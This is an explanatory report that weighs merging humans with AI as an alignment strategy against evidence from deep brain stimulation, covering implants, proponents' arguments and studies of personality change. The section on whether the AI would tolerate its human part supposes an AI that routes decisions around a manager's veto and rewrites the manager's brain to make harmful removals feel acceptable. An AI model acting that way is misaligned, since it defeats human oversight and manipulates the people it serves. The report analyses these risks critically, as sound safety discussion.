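# Merging with AI as an alignment strategy: what deep brain stimulation shows

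## What is meant by merging with AI, and what is deep brain stimulation?

Merging with artificial intelligence (AI) means connecting a person to an AI system so closely that the two can act as one agent. Some technologists favour it as a safety measure because they think an AI that is part of us would share our goals and so serve them. The connection would usually run through a device in or near the brain. Nobody has built such a merger, but doctors have used deep brain stimulation (DBS) since the 1980s, mostly to treat Parkinson's disease. Surgeons place electrodes deep in the brain, and a small generator sends electrical pulses through them, usually around the clock and for years.

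Proponents of merging with AI want it to solve the problem of alignment, which is getting an AI system to act on the aims and values of the people it should serve. This is hard because a designer has to put an aim into a form that a machine can pursue, and that form may not match the aim. Suppose a hospital asks an AI system to shorten its waiting list, and the system removes every patient who fails to answer a letter within a week. The list gets shorter, but people who need operations do not get them. The system worked as instructed, but the instruction left out the patients' care, which was what mattered to the hospital. A hospital would probably catch this mistake. The larger worry is that systems more capable than the people who check them might pursue a wrong aim in ways those people cannot see or stop.

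### Reading from the brain and writing to it

A brain-computer interface is a device that connects the brain to a computer. It can record neural activity (called reading) or change it with electrical or other stimulation (called writing). Some do both.

Most of the implants that make the news only read brain activity. *From Thought to Action* (2025), an article in a Georgetown law review, describes two of them. In January 2024 Noland Arbaugh, who is quadriplegic, became the first person to receive a Neuralink implant, and within weeks was playing chess on a screen by thinking about moving a hand. A few months later, researchers at the University of California, Davis switched on an implant in Casey Harrell, who had lost the ability to speak, and it turned Harrell's brain activity into text with roughly 97% accuracy. Keith Thomas, who was paralysed from the chest down in a diving accident,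 has electrode arrays that both read brain activity and deliver stimulation, according to The Scientist.

Usage of the term "brain-computer interface" varies. Becher, in *Brain Computer Interfaces (BCI), Explained*, defines it as a device that turns brain signals into commands for a machine, which covers only reading from the brain. Smedley (2025) lists DBS and brain-computer interfaces as separate kinds of neurotechnology. The wider sense, which includes writing to the brain, suits the question of merging better, because a merger would presumably need both directions. Reading alone lets a person operate a machine, much as with a keyboard but without hands. For the machine to reach the person's thinking other than through the eyes and ears, a device must also write to the brain. Merge Labs, a start-up that announced itself in January 2026 with over $250 million in funding, plans to do both,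 using ultrasound instead of electrodes.

Mistakes in reading brain activity are also easier for the user to notice than mistakes in writing to it. When a reading device makes a mistake, the cursor lands in the wrong place and the user can see it. A mistake in writing alters the brain activity that the user would need to notice it.

### The implant

DBS writes to the brain by stimulating it with electrical current. The part that sits in the brain is the lead, a thin insulated wire about 1.3 millimetres across, with electrodes (also called contacts) near its tip. *Past, Present, and Future of Deep Brain Stimulation* (Frey, Cagle and colleagues, 2022) describes the conventional electrodes as four metal rings, each 1.5 millimetres long, with gaps of 0.5 or 1.5 millimetres between them. Newer leads split the middle rings into segments so a clinician can direct the current towards one side.

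To place the lead, the surgical team typically fixes a frame to the patient's skull, takes a scan with the frame on, and aligns the scan with an earlier magnetic resonance image. This gives every point in the brain coordinates relative to the frame. Many teams also record from nerve cells while inserting the lead, to check its position. Frey and colleagues report that surgeons adjust the lead in as many as 20 to 40% of cases because of these recordings. An extension cable then connects the lead to the pulse generator, a battery-powered unit that weighs 40 to 67 grams and usually sits in the chest. Richardson and Whitney (2025), in *Deep Brain Stimulation*, compare it to a pacemaker.

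Rechargeable generators are rated for 15 years. Others have to be surgically replaced sooner, and estimates of when a battery will run out are not always accurate. If it runs out, symptoms can return suddenly, which is an emergency for some patients.

### Programming

Someone then has to choose three settings for the pulses. Amplitude is the strength of each pulse, in milliamperes or volts. Pulse width is how long each pulse lasts, in microseconds (millionths of a second). Frequency is the number of pulses per second, in hertz. Multiplying the three gives the charge delivered per second. At 2 milliamperes, 60 microseconds and 130 hertz, that is 15.6 microcoulombs, an ordinary dose. *Stimulation settings in subthalamic nucleus deep brain stimulation for parkinson's disease* (Schedlich-Teufer, Brandt and colleagues, 2026) reports medians between 14.4 and 18.7 microcoulombs per second across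 groups of patients a year after surgery.

Raising the amplitude or the pulse width enlarges the region of tissue that the pulses activate. Clinicians can only estimate that region from a model, and the usual model wrongly assumes that brain tissue conducts equally well in all directions. The most helpful frequency may depend on the symptom. Schedlich-Teufer and colleagues, summarising earlier trials, write that 60 to 85 hertz may help with walking and balance, whereas tremor gets worse at low frequencies and may respond better above 130 hertz.

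*The Place of Local Field Potentials in Deep Brain Stimulation Programming* describes the standard first programming session. The clinician tests the contacts one at a time, holding pulse width at 60 microseconds and frequency at 130 hertz while raising the amplitude in steps of 0.5. In Parkinson's disease the most useful sign is rigidity, because it usually eases within seconds, so the clinician bends and straightens the patient's wrist to feel for the change. For each contact, the clinician finds the lowest amplitude that helps and the lowest that causes an unwanted effect, such as slurred speech or a muscle contraction. The best contact is one that helps at a low amplitude and causes unwanted effects only at a high one.

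Many centres wait four to eight weeks after surgery before starting stimulation, because inserting the lead has a temporary effect of its own that can mask the effect of the current. In *Fundamentals of deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease in clinical practice*, Moscovich, de Aquino and colleagues (2024) consider this interval reasonable and add that no evidence-based guideline fixes the pulse width or the frequency. A pulse width of 60 microseconds became standard partly because early devices could not go lower.

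The first settings also tend to change. Schedlich-Teufer and colleagues followed 145 patients at a clinic in Cologne. Three months after surgery, 59% were still on the basic programme, which used one contact level and 60-microsecond pulses at 130 hertz. After a year, only 26% were. Between visits, patients could usually adjust the amplitude themselves with a handheld device, within limits set by the clinic. Some newer systems also read brain signals and adjust their own output, which is called adaptive stimulation. *BRAIN Initiative Research Leads to FDA Approval of Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation*, from the NIH BRAIN Initiative, describes the research behind its approval in the United States.

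### Conditions, targets and numbers

Where the lead goes depends on the illness. The approval dates below come from Frey and colleagues; Sremic, Krsek and Baticic (2025), *Deep Brain Stimulation*; and Shea, Feigen and colleagues (2025), *Mechanisms of DBS*. A humanitarian exemption is a US route for devices that serve few patients, and it requires less proof of benefit than full approval.

| Condition | Main targets | Standing in the United States |
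|---|---|---|
| Essential tremor (shaking, mostly of the hands) | Ventral intermediate nucleus of the thalamus | Approved 1997 |
| Parkinson's disease | Subthalamic nucleus or internal globus pallidus; the thalamus where tremor dominates | Approved 1997 for severe tremor, 2002 more broadly |
| Dystonia (involuntary, twisting muscle contractions) | Internal globus pallidus or subthalamic nucleus | Humanitarian exemption, 2003 |
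| Obsessive-compulsive disorder | Anterior limb of the internal capsule, a bundle of fibres | Humanitarian exemption, 2009 |
| Depression that resists treatment | Subcallosal cingulate, medial forebrain bundle and others | Experimental |

Epilepsy is also an approved use. The most important target for this report is the subthalamic nucleus, a small structure involved in movement and in holding back hasty choices. Its motor part lies within millimetres of parts tied to thinking and emotion. Moscovich and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which stimulating the subthalamic nucleus and the globus pallidus gave very similar benefits overall, but the subthalamic nucleus allowed a larger cut in medication and the globus pallidus had better behavioural outcomes. Patients usually reduce their dopamine drugs by 40 to 60% within weeks or months of subthalamic surgery, so a change in behaviour after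 the operation could be due to the reduced medication as well as the stimulation.

Psychiatric uses are much less common, but they bear more directly on merging because doctors intend to change what goes on in the patient's mind. Shea and colleagues describe an early case from 1999, in which a 39-year-old woman who had lived with severe obsessive-compulsive disorder for more than 20 years felt almost instant relief from anxiety and obsessive thinking. The relief vanished when the stimulation stopped. After two weeks of constant stimulation, her parents reported that about 90% of her compulsive behaviour had gone. A single case is weak evidence, but a 2015 meta-analysis found an overall response rate of 60%. Results for depression conflict, and Sremic and colleagues note that some studies found no reduction in symptoms. *Has Deep Brain Stimulation Shown Its Full Potential in Treatment-Resistant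 Depression?*, a review of the trials, found periods of stimulation ranging from one week to 11 years.

Most DBS patients on record have Parkinson's disease. *Deep Brain Stimulation for Movement Disorders in Spain* counted 4,883 hospital admissions for implantation between 2002 and 2019, and 82.6% of them were for Parkinson's. The average age in the Cologne group was 63. Much of what we know about living with DBS therefore comes from people in late middle age or older who have a progressive brain disease.

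*Proceedings of the 13th annual deep brain stimulation think tank* (Fleeting, Moraud and colleagues, 2026) gives the most recent worldwide estimate, 300,000 or more devices implanted. One patient may have had several, since generators wear out and early models powered only one lead, so a person with leads on both sides of the brain needed two. Counts of patients are lower. Medtronic's *BrainSense™ Adaptive DBS and BrainSense™ Electrode Identifier* reports 185,000 patients over more than 30 years for the company's own systems, and Scientific American's *Smart Brain-Zapping Implants Could Revolutionize Parkinson's Treatment* reports about 200,000 for Parkinson's disease alone. The total number of patients seems to be somewhere above 200,000.

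### What stimulation does to the tissue

Researchers still don't fully understand why the treatment works. They first thought the pulses silenced the cells around the electrode, because the results look so much like those of destroying the same tissue. Shea and colleagues describe animal experiments in which local cells did fire less, but also others in which the stimulated region sent out more signals than before. The "informational lesion" hypothesis could explain both findings. On this view, the pulses drive nerve fibres in a regular rhythm that masks whatever pattern the cells would otherwise have passed on, so the tissue stays active but the faulty signal no longer gets through.

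In Parkinson's disease, a good candidate for the faulty signal is excessively synchronized firing in the subthalamic nucleus at 13 to 30 cycles per second. Both levodopa (the standard drug) and high-frequency stimulation suppress this synchrony. *Shared pathway-specific network mechanisms of dopamine and deep brain stimulation* reports recordings from several brain sites in patients during surgery, and finds that stimulation also mimics dopamine in reducing excess synchrony between regions.

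The most direct evidence on the cells themselves comes from mice. In *Differential synaptic depression mediates the therapeutic effect of deep brain stimulation*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) used fluorescent sensors to record activity in the subthalamic nucleus during stimulation. After a brief burst, the cells there went quiet, while the fibres leading into the nucleus became more active. Release of the main excitatory transmitter fell further than release of the main inhibitory one, which shifted the balance towards inhibition. Quieting the same cells chemically, without current, gave the same benefit in mice with a form of Parkinson's disease, but exciting them did not help. These results strongly support the old idea that stimulation works by quieting cells, at least for this nucleus and in mice. It is less clear how this would apply to the internal capsule, which is mostly fibres.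 Li and colleagues write that the field still lacks a unifying explanation.

The effect of stimulation also depends on more than its location. Fleeting and colleagues describe work by the neurologist Michael Fox and co-workers, who compared patients whose electrodes connected to the same memory circuit. Stimulation connected to that circuit was associated with cognitive decline in Parkinson's disease and with improvement in Alzheimer's disease.

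Clinicians tune deep brain stimulation mostly by trying settings and watching what happens. This works well for a stiff wrist, because the effect is visible in seconds. In obsessive-compulsive disorder, mood and anxiety can improve at once while the obsessions fade gradually, and Shea and colleagues find no evidence that a visible emotional response during programming predicts how the patient will do. Tuning a device that altered a person's thinking would more often be like treating obsessive-compulsive disorder than like treating a stiff wrist.

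### Why deep brain stimulation is a test case

DBS is a natural place to test the idea of merging because it is the largest long-term record of people living with devices that write to the deep brain. In *Is the Personal Identity Debate a "Threat" to Neurosurgical Patients?* (2017), the philosopher Sven Nyholm already speaks of "merging" with a piece of medical technology and, in effect, getting an on/off switch between modes of functioning. Researchers can compare the same person with the current on and off, and can ask patients and their families what has changed. The comparison between DBS and AI has limits, most plainly that a pulse generator has no aims of its own. The question is whether these patients' experience gives any good reason to expect that an AI joined to a person's brain would keep serving that person's aims.

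## How is merging with AI supposed to make AI safe?

The best-known case for merging comes from Elon Musk, who helped to found the AI company OpenAI and started Neuralink in 2016. He gave an early version of it to Sam Altman, who now runs OpenAI, in the interview *Elon Musk on How to Build the Future* (2016). Musk argued that people already have a digital layer, their phones, computers and email, which makes them close to superhuman. But he thought they were limited by bandwidth, the rate at which information can pass between the person and the machine. A much faster link to the cortex, the outer part of the brain that does most of our thinking, would turn the person and the digital layer into an "AI human symbiote". Musk said that if anyone who wanted this could have it, that would also solve the control problem, because "we are the AI, collectively".

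The control problem usually means keeping a very capable AI system under human control. In that interview Musk was more worried that a company, a dictator or a thief might get sole possession of a powerful AI and misuse it. Spreading AI widely is a sensible answer to that worry, but it doesn't explain why the AI would do what any of its many owners want. A million people who each have a disobedient AI are not obviously safer than one person who has one.

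### Bandwidth, and an AI that feels like oneself

Musk filled part of this gap a year later, when he talked to the writer Tim Urban for Wait But Why's *Neuralink and the Brain's Magical Future*. He told Urban that if the connection is too slow, there is little point in it, and the AI will go its own way. The more separate the AI is, the more it is "other", and the more likely it is to turn on us. With a fast enough connection, Musk argued, it would become part of the person. He compared this to how the cortex relates to the limbic system, a group of older brain structures involved in emotion and drives. In his account, the cortex is much more intelligent, yet the two work well together, and he had told Altman that he had never found anyone who wanted to be rid of either. An AI layer would relate to the cortex in the same way that the cortex relates to the limbic system.

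Urban compares being merged with an AI to having a limbic system. When you are hungry, you say "I'm hungry" rather than blaming your limbic system. In the same way, if the AI solved a problem, you would feel that you had solved it, and if it disagreed with you, you would feel in two minds. Urban admits that he found this idea hard to hold on to. It made sense to him one night, but the next day he was again picturing an outside system that talked to him.

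It isn't clear how much we could learn from the feeling that a thought is one's own. Such a thought can still come from a system with other aims, and the feeling then makes the problem harder to notice. Urban describes this danger with hackers, who might break into an interface and change a person's vote or even identity without the person ever knowing. Any AI that could write to the brain could do the same, even if it hadn't been hacked.

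The difference in speed is also a problem. Teslarati, a news site that follows Musk's companies, reports his estimate that a person typing communicates at about 10 bits per second and a computer at a trillion, which makes the computer 100 billion times faster. In a 2024 podcast interview quoted by the website Muskwiki, he compared the AI's side of such a conversation to "talking to a tree". An interface a million times faster than typing would still leave the computer 100,000 times faster. Urban pointed out to Musk that a computer would go on thinking far more quickly than a person however good the connection was. Musk replied that more bandwidth would not solve every problem but was "directionally correct". That seems fair, but it is a much weaker claim than the one he made in 2016, that merging solves the control problem.

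### One team instead of two species

In *The Merge* (2017), Altman argues from conflict rather than bandwidth. He expects two species to fight if both want to be dominant and only one can be, and he thinks people and superhuman AI could end up in that position. He would rather have a single team whose members all care about one another's well-being, so he calls a merge "probably our best-case scenario". The alternative he sees is that humanity serves as a "biological bootloader" for digital intelligence. A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer's main software and then has no further role.

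Altman thinks a merge could take different forms, from electrodes to a very close friendship with a chatbot. He believes it has already begun, citing phones that tell us what to do and when, and social media feeds that determine how we feel. He also finds it very hard to resist what the algorithms push him to do. This example fits poorly with a safety argument, because the machines are steering the person. The "one team" idea also leaves open the original question of whether the AI would care about us, because putting two parties on the same team does not make them care about each other.

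Ray Kurzweil, the computer scientist who popularised the idea of a technological "singularity", has yet another motive. *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup* (Oreskovic, 2026) reports that in September he became an adviser to Subsense, a company that hopes to get charged nanoparticles into the brain through the nose and control them from a cap fitted with magnetic coils. Subsense is still experimenting on mice. Kurzweil said the ultimate aim was to merge the smartphone with the brain, because a device outside the body slows our access to AI. He also said that the whole point of humans is to expand who we are. This is an argument for becoming more capable, and it would hold even if AI were not dangerous.

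The entrepreneur D. Scott Phoenix holds a view closer to Altman's. Center for Genetics and Society (2026) reports that Phoenix told the TED conference in 2026 that the merger of humans and AI is "the next major transition", and that people will resist brain chips for a while and then give in, as they did with smartphones. The programme notes to Phoenix's talk, *Why humans should merge with AI*, sum up the advice as "eat the AI". According to Recall's *Why Humans Should Merge with AI* (2026), a summary of the talk, Phoenix compares this merger to the one between two cells, about two billion years ago, that gave complex cells their mitochondria, which supply their energy. On this view, an AI that stays separate from us will replace us.

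The mitochondrion is probably the best precedent anyone has offered, because two organisms with separate interests became one. Their interests aligned because neither could reproduce without the other anymore. But an AI system's owners can copy it and run it with no person attached, so it doesn't need a human partner to survive unless someone builds it that way.

### Merge Labs, and Musk's forecast

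Merge Labs, a start-up named after the idea, says little about safety. Altman co-founded the company in a personal capacity, and OpenAI was the largest investor in its first funding round. The Nightly's *Sam Altman’s Merge raises $367m to link brains and computers* (the amount is in Australian dollars) says the company plans medical products first and consumer products later.

OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) justifies the investment by saying that technology becomes more useful each time people get a more direct way to express what they want. It describes the start-up's mission as bridging biological and artificial intelligence to increase human ability, agency and experience. It does not give making AI safer as a reason for the investment. OpenAI expects brain-computer interfaces to rely on AI that interprets the user's intent from limited and noisy signals. If so, an AI within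 the interface would decide what the person meant before any other system acted on it, and for the interface to be safe, that AI would have to be trustworthy too.

Musk has kept to the safety argument for longer. In Axios' *Elon Musk*, he said that humans must merge with machines to overcome the "existential threat" of AI, and warned that we might otherwise end up like the other primates, which now live in small corners of the world or in zoos. *Boosting Your Brain With a Chip Carries a Price* (Olson, 2026) reports that in January 2026 he was still presenting Neuralink as a way for people to keep pace with superintelligent AI. According to *The Merge*, Vance's cover story for LIFE magazine, he also expects humans and machines to become one.

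In July 2026, though, Musk told The Economist that AI may exceed the sum of human intelligence in about five years. He said humans were unlikely to be in control in ten years' time, and compared them to chimpanzees, which nobody would expect to be in charge of a much more intelligent species (transcript, *Elon Musk on AI*, 2026). The Economist's *Elon Musk gives future-gazing vision for humanity* adds that he thinks AI will eventually control almost everything.

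This is hard to reconcile with "we are the AI, collectively". Perhaps by "humans" Musk means people who have not merged, and he counts the symbiotes on the AI side. Or perhaps he no longer expects merging to keep anyone in control. In another interview he said he wanted humans to be at least along for the ride, and that he found it difficult to imagine them in charge of AI if they held 1% of the combined intelligence.

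The most charitable reading is about timing. Musk told Urban in 2017 that digital superintelligence must not come too far ahead of a merged interface, and guessed that people with no disability would be able to use one in 8 to 10 years, which means by 2027 at the latest. Silverman reports in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* that in November 2026 Neuralink had permission to start its first pivotal trial, in people with paralysis. A pivotal trial is the kind that can support an application for approval. Someone could consistently believe that merging is the best plan and that it will come too late.

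Even so, the chimpanzee comparison is a problem for the case for merging. A chimpanzee that could signal to its keepers faster would still live in the zoo. If a large enough gap in intelligence determines who is in charge, more bandwidth helps only to the extent that it narrows the gap.

### Two other uses for the same devices

Merging with AI is one of three ways brain-computer interfaces might help with the dangers of AI. The other two are enhancement and alignment aid, and people often confuse the three. *Brain-Computer Interfaces and AI Alignment*, an essay by niplav that collects the arguments on both sides, takes this division from Robert Long.

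Enhancement means making people more intelligent. An interface might let someone look up facts in the middle of a conversation, hold eleven items in mind instead of seven, or send a colleague a complicated mental model without explaining it. People with these abilities might solve the alignment problem sooner, or might manage without superhuman AI. Any AI would remain separate from them. The main drawback niplav sees is that the people racing to build more powerful AI could use the same devices, which would speed up their work too.

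The third use, alignment aid, treats the brain as a source of training data. Developers often teach an AI system what people want by asking them to judge its answers. A recording of brain activity might carry more information than a yes or a no, such as that someone approves of an answer but finds it slightly creepy. This would only require reading brain activity, possibly without surgery. Nobody has shown that it works better than asking people to rate answers from one to ten, but the proposal is modest and testable, and its success doesn't depend on merging.

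### The argument, premise by premise

None of the proponents sets the merger argument out in full. Put together from what they say, it runs roughly like this:

1. AI systems will become far more capable than people, and nobody is going to stop this.
2. An AI that stays separate from us may have aims that conflict with ours, and in a conflict the more capable side would win.
3. A close and fast enough connection makes a person and an AI into one agent.
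4. That agent acts on the person's aims.
5. If enough people merge, AI as a whole will act on humanity's aims.

Many people who think merging is a bad idea accept the first two premises. The third is Urban's claim that "it would feel like me", which has the difficulties already mentioned. The fifth has a political problem. Billions of symbiotes could disagree as violently as billions of people do now, and people who had not merged would still face a more capable species.

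The argument depends most on its fourth premise, which proponents say least about. Even if the person and the AI become one agent with one set of aims, proponents still have to show whose aims those are. Similarly, when a large firm buys a small one, the two become a single company, but nobody assumes that the small firm's owners will run it.

Supporters of merging cite the cortex and the limbic system as an example of a smarter system coexisting peacefully with a simpler one. niplav objects that the limbic system isn't much like a person joined to a superhuman AI, because we don't usually think of the two brain systems as a weaker and a stronger optimiser with different goals. One could also object that the two systems grew in the same body and die with it, and that the cortex can't copy itself and leave, as an AI might.

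The fourth premise is true, and stays true, only if four conditions hold. Suppose a teacher merges with an AI that helps run her life, and she wants, among other things, to spend more time with her elderly father.

The first assumption is that the combined system acts on the person's preferences. In her case, it clears Sunday afternoons for the visits. The assumption would fail if the system filled those afternoons with something its developer preferred, or if it misread what she wanted.

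The second is stability, which means the connection does not change her preferences in ways she would reject. If after a year she no longer cares about visiting, the system serves her preferences perfectly, since none of them conflict with what it does. But if the connection caused that change, and she would have been appalled to hear of it beforehand, the merger has aligned her with the AI.

The third assumption is that she can agree to the merger with a fair understanding of it, and can withdraw later. A merger that nobody can leave is a poor safety measure, because the first two assumptions might fail at any time.

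The fourth assumption, share, is that the human part keeps real influence as the AI becomes more capable. A person's wishes may count for a lot when the AI is about as clever as she is but very little ten years later, even if nobody chose this change.

All four assumptions require the person teaching the AI to survive the merger. The philosopher Susan Schneider argues that the person may not, in which case the AI would have nobody to serve.

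Deep brain stimulation gives evidence on direction, stability and permission, because it acts on parts of the brain involved in wanting and choosing, and because patients have to agree to it. It gives almost no evidence on share, because a pulse generator doesn't grow more intelligent than the patient, so we can assess that assumption only by argument.

### Is it more than a faster connection?

Nobody has said precisely what merging would consist of, which makes any of this hard to test. niplav looked for a clear public account of how merging would make AI go well, found none, and thought it worrying that a whole company rested on the idea. Erler and Müller (2025) discuss Musk's reasoning from a philosophical angle in *The use and abuse of artificial intelligence (AI) for human enhancement*, and also find the details much less clear than the motive. Even Strad, a sympathetic writer on the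 Effective Altruism Forum, admits to not knowing what merging with an AI really means or whether it would give us full control of the AI.

niplav therefore tries out several things it could mean. The person might supply the values: the AI shows possible outcomes, the brain signals how desirable each one is, and the AI looks for a way to reach the best. This would be simplest if there were a place in the brain that held our ultimate goals, separate from our habits and our means to other ends, but niplav doubts that there is. Or the person might supply some of the thinking. If long-term planning is where an AI is most likely to go wrong, a human could do that part and leave the short-term planning to the machine. A third possibility is that the person can overrule the AI's behaviour at will. A fourth is that the person follows the AI's reasoning as it happens and stops it when it starts to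 plan something bad.

These are reasonable ideas, and the last one in particular sounds useful. But as niplav points out, someone at a keyboard can already do nearly all of this, only more slowly. People rate outcomes, write plans, overrule programs and inspect an AI's workings without an implant. If these methods don't make an AI safe at normal speed, doing them faster probably won't either.

Erler and Müller distinguish enhancements, which improve a person's own functioning, from tools, which do the job for them. A calculator gives you the right answer to a long multiplication without making you any better at arithmetic. An AI that delivered finished conclusions straight to the brain would also be a tool, even if the conclusions felt like the person's own. The teacher would know what to do next without having worked out why, so she would be badly placed to notice when the answer was wrong.

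### How much influence would the person keep?

The objection to the share assumption is that the person becomes the bottleneck. While the AI is the weaker partner, the person improves the pair's performance. Once the AI is better than people at most of the pair's tasks, the person mainly slows it down. In an invented example, an AI makes 1,000 decisions an hour, and the person connected to it can properly weigh 20.

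| | Decisions by the AI per hour | Decisions the person can weigh per hour | Share the person weighs |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1,000 | 20 | 2% |
| After the interface becomes ten times better | 1,000 | 200 | 20% |
| After the AI becomes ten times faster | 10,000 | 200 | 2% |

The better interface helps a lot, but only until the AI becomes fast enough to cancel the gain. If the AI doubled in speed every year, a tenfold improvement in the interface would be offset in a little over three years. niplav similarly argues that an interface that makes people twice as good at supervising an AI loses its advantage as soon as the AI becomes twice as capable.

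The table is also based on an assumption that favors the interface, which is that a tenfold better connection lets someone weigh ten times as many decisions. But the person still has to think about the information once it reaches the brain, and at some point the thinking will take longer than the transfer.

The AI could instead wait for the person's approval each time. At the start, the person would need 50 hours to approve one hour of the AI's work. The better interface would cut that to five hours, but it would rise to 50 again once the AI sped up. By then, a rival that ran its AI without waiting would be far ahead.

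Kaj Sotala and Roman Yampolskiy collected several versions of this objection in a 2015 survey of ideas for dealing with dangerous AI. The AI researcher Hugo de Garis argued that a computer could have so much more processing power than a brain that a hybrid of the two would barely differ from a pure AI. Kurzweil supports connecting brains to computers, but he agreed, writing in 2001 that this would let people keep pace for only a couple of additional decades. The philosopher Nick Bostrom raised the bleaker possibility that people who hand over one skill after another to modules without consciousness will outcompete those who don't, until nobody experiences anything.

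A defender of merging can reply that influence shouldn't be measured by counting decisions. The head of a large organisation sees a tiny fraction of what happens there and can still be in charge, because staff bring them the important questions. If only 15 of the AI's 1,000 decisions mattered to the person, 20 an hour would be plenty. This shows that a 2% share need not be a disaster. But at that speed, the AI would have to pick out the 15. To do that well, it must know what matters to the person and be willing to raise it even when the person might say no. An AI that did this reliably would already be mostly aligned.

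### Would the AI put up with its human part?

So far the person has lost influence only by being slow, but an AI with its own aims would also have a reason to get around the person. niplav bases this objection on the common argument that a system will usually achieve more of its goal, whatever that is, if nobody can interfere. Suppose the hospital system that shortens its waiting list by removing patients who don't answer letters is connected to a manager who can veto the removals. The list would be shorter if the manager never used the veto, so the system could send doubtful cases through a route the manager doesn't see. If it could write to the manager's brain, it might also make the removals feel fine to the manager.

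For this reason, niplav thinks connecting brains to AI could make things worse. People have long experience of others trying to manipulate them through speech, and some ability to resist it, but the brain has had no such practice against interference with its own cells. An interface that only read brain activity would avoid this danger, but it could still help the AI learn how people work, and it would fall short of what Musk and Urban have in mind.

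Those who favour merging often answer that it will happen gradually, with people and AI developing together. Strad suggests that an AI that grew up as part of us would have motives more firmly tied to ours than any we could program into it. The futurist John M. Smart is hopeful for similar reasons, and expects AI to help create a more local and pluralistic world, something like an ecosystem. Sotala and Yampolskiy give the idea some support, writing that an extension built on the same basic architecture as the brain, and gradually integrated with it, might leave a person roughly human-like and with their original values. Connecting the brain to programs that work very differently, they write, could instead give people "cyborg values".

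Going slowly would let people check after each step whether they still wanted what they used to want, and stop if they didn't. In the invented example, nobody would make the AI ten times faster until the interface had caught up. But someone would have to hold the AI back, and neither Musk nor Altman thinks anyone can. People would also have to notice the changes, and Altman observes in *The Merge* that gradual processes are hard to notice. And an extension that worked like a brain might well be slower than an AI designed without that restriction, in which case the bottleneck would return.

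niplav acknowledges that the objection about the AI's motives depends on the AI being a maximiser, a system that tries to get as much as it can of one thing. A system that stopped once the waiting list was short enough, or that treated the manager's veto as part of its job, would have much less reason to get rid of the manager. niplav adds that nobody had yet worked out exactly how to specify such a system. A close connection to one could be worth having, because the person could follow its reasoning in real time and correct honest mistakes early. But the developers would have to solve most of the alignment problem before they connected anybody. After going through the arguments, niplav raised an estimate of the value of this research by about half, but still preferred other approaches.

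## Does deep brain stimulation change personality?

The stability assumption is about people's preferences, but studies of DBS patients have mostly measured personality, a person's fairly stable pattern of feeling, thinking, wanting and behaving. Most of the patients had Parkinson's disease. In the most careful study, few patients reported losing a trait they valued, while nearly half reported a gain. But some patients do change for the worse, and relatives often notice more change than the patients do. It is also hard to tell how much of any change comes from the electrical current.

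### The dispute over the evidence

Ethicists have often written about personality change after DBS as though it were an established effect. In *Deflating the "DBS causes personality changes" bubble*, Gilbert, Viaña and Ineichen (2018) reviewed more than 1,535 articles for evidence that DBS changes a patient's personality, identity, agency, authenticity, autonomy or self. They found that a growing number of theoretical papers mentioned such changes, but very few first-hand studies supported them. According to *Evidence-Based Neuroethics, Deep Brain Stimulation and Personality*, a reply by Pugh, Pycroft and colleagues (2018), only 12.5% of the first-hand studies in the review provided significant evidence of a link, and the eight that investigated the question all lacked a control group.

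Without a control group, a change after surgery could have many explanations. Patients might be struggling to fit back into social life, or the operation might have removed symptoms that had been masking an older psychiatric problem. The researchers behind two of the first-hand studies favoured explanations of this kind, but ethicists later cited such work as evidence that DBS changes personality.

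The literature is still short of data. *Current Neuroethical Perspectives on Deep Brain Stimulation and Neuromodulation for Neuropsychiatric Disorders* (Shaw, Pyreddy and colleagues, 2025) surveyed ten years of writing on the ethics of DBS and related techniques. Of the 77 texts included, 65 were opinion or review, 10 were interview studies, and only 2 contained quantitative data. These counts give a fair idea of what the ethical debate has been based on, but they somewhat understate the evidence, because the survey only covered texts that discussed ethics, and a clinical study of personality scores may not.

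Pugh and colleagues accept much of the criticism. They agree that the changes seem relatively rare and that ethicists should fit their claims to the data. But they disagree with Gilbert and colleagues about how much we could learn from better trials. Gilbert's team wanted future studies to include control groups, partly to find out whether stimulation changes personality directly or whether people change because their illness has eased.

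Suppose a man becomes impulsive after surgery. He moves easily and spends money he doesn't have when the device is on, but is stiff and careful again when it is off. The current may be acting on the circuits that restrain his impulses, or he may be spending more because he can now get to the shops. We can't tell which by switching the device on and off, and Pugh and colleagues expect a considerable number of patients to be like him.

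The test would be more useful if the patient showed only one of the two effects. If he became impulsive without moving any better, stimulation would be the likely cause. If he moved better and stayed careful, relief from illness evidently doesn't have to make a person impulsive. When both effects occur, researchers need a comparison group that started out equally ill and improved just as much without DBS.

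Such people are hard to find, because DBS is often used only after other treatments have failed. Surgeons can also treat some of these illnesses by destroying a small piece of brain tissue, but that is largely irreversible, and in Parkinson's disease it helps less and has more adverse effects than DBS. Pugh and colleagues think it would be ethically dubious to run such a trial just to answer this question.

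They also doubt that the answer matters much. They would rather ask whether the change matters morally, because a patient with no other effective treatment faces the same change whatever its cause. That makes sense in a clinic, but the cause matters a great deal for merging with AI. A healthy person who merged with an AI would have no illness to recover from and no Parkinson's drugs to cut down. We can therefore learn little about merging from changes in DBS patients that come from recovery or reduced medication, and much more from changes caused by the current.

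Gilbert and colleagues answered Pugh's group and other critics in *Deflating the Deep Brain Stimulation Causes Personality Changes Bubble* (2020). They argued that only valid, replicable data could settle whether DBS changes personality. They also warned that if people delay or refuse the operation because of unfounded claims in the ethics literature, the researchers who made those claims bear great responsibility. But they called unintended changes a critical ethical concern, and wrote that the field needed reliable instruments to investigate whether DBS alone was responsible.

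The two sides therefore disagree less than they first appear to. Neither thinks that anyone has shown personality change to be common or ruled it out.

### The traits patients most feared losing

*A Patient-Centered Perspective on Changes in Personal Characteristics After Deep Brain Stimulation* (Merner, Frazier and colleagues, 2024) is the study that comes closest to testing the stability assumption. It followed 49 people with Parkinson's disease at the Cleveland Clinic, along with a care partner for each, usually a spouse. Before surgery, every patient named the three personal characteristics they most feared losing. They most often chose traits linked to positive emotion, such as humour and optimism. Patients and partners then marked on a line how strongly the patient showed each trait, once before surgery and again 6 and 12 months after it.

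On average, both the patients' and the partners' ratings went up. The researchers also looked at individual patients, and counted a change as meaningful if a rating moved by at least one standard deviation (a measure of how widely scores are spread) in the first six months. By their own ratings, 23 patients gained on at least one of their three traits, 4 lost on at least one, and the other 22 had no meaningful change. By their partners' ratings, 21 patients gained and 4 lost.

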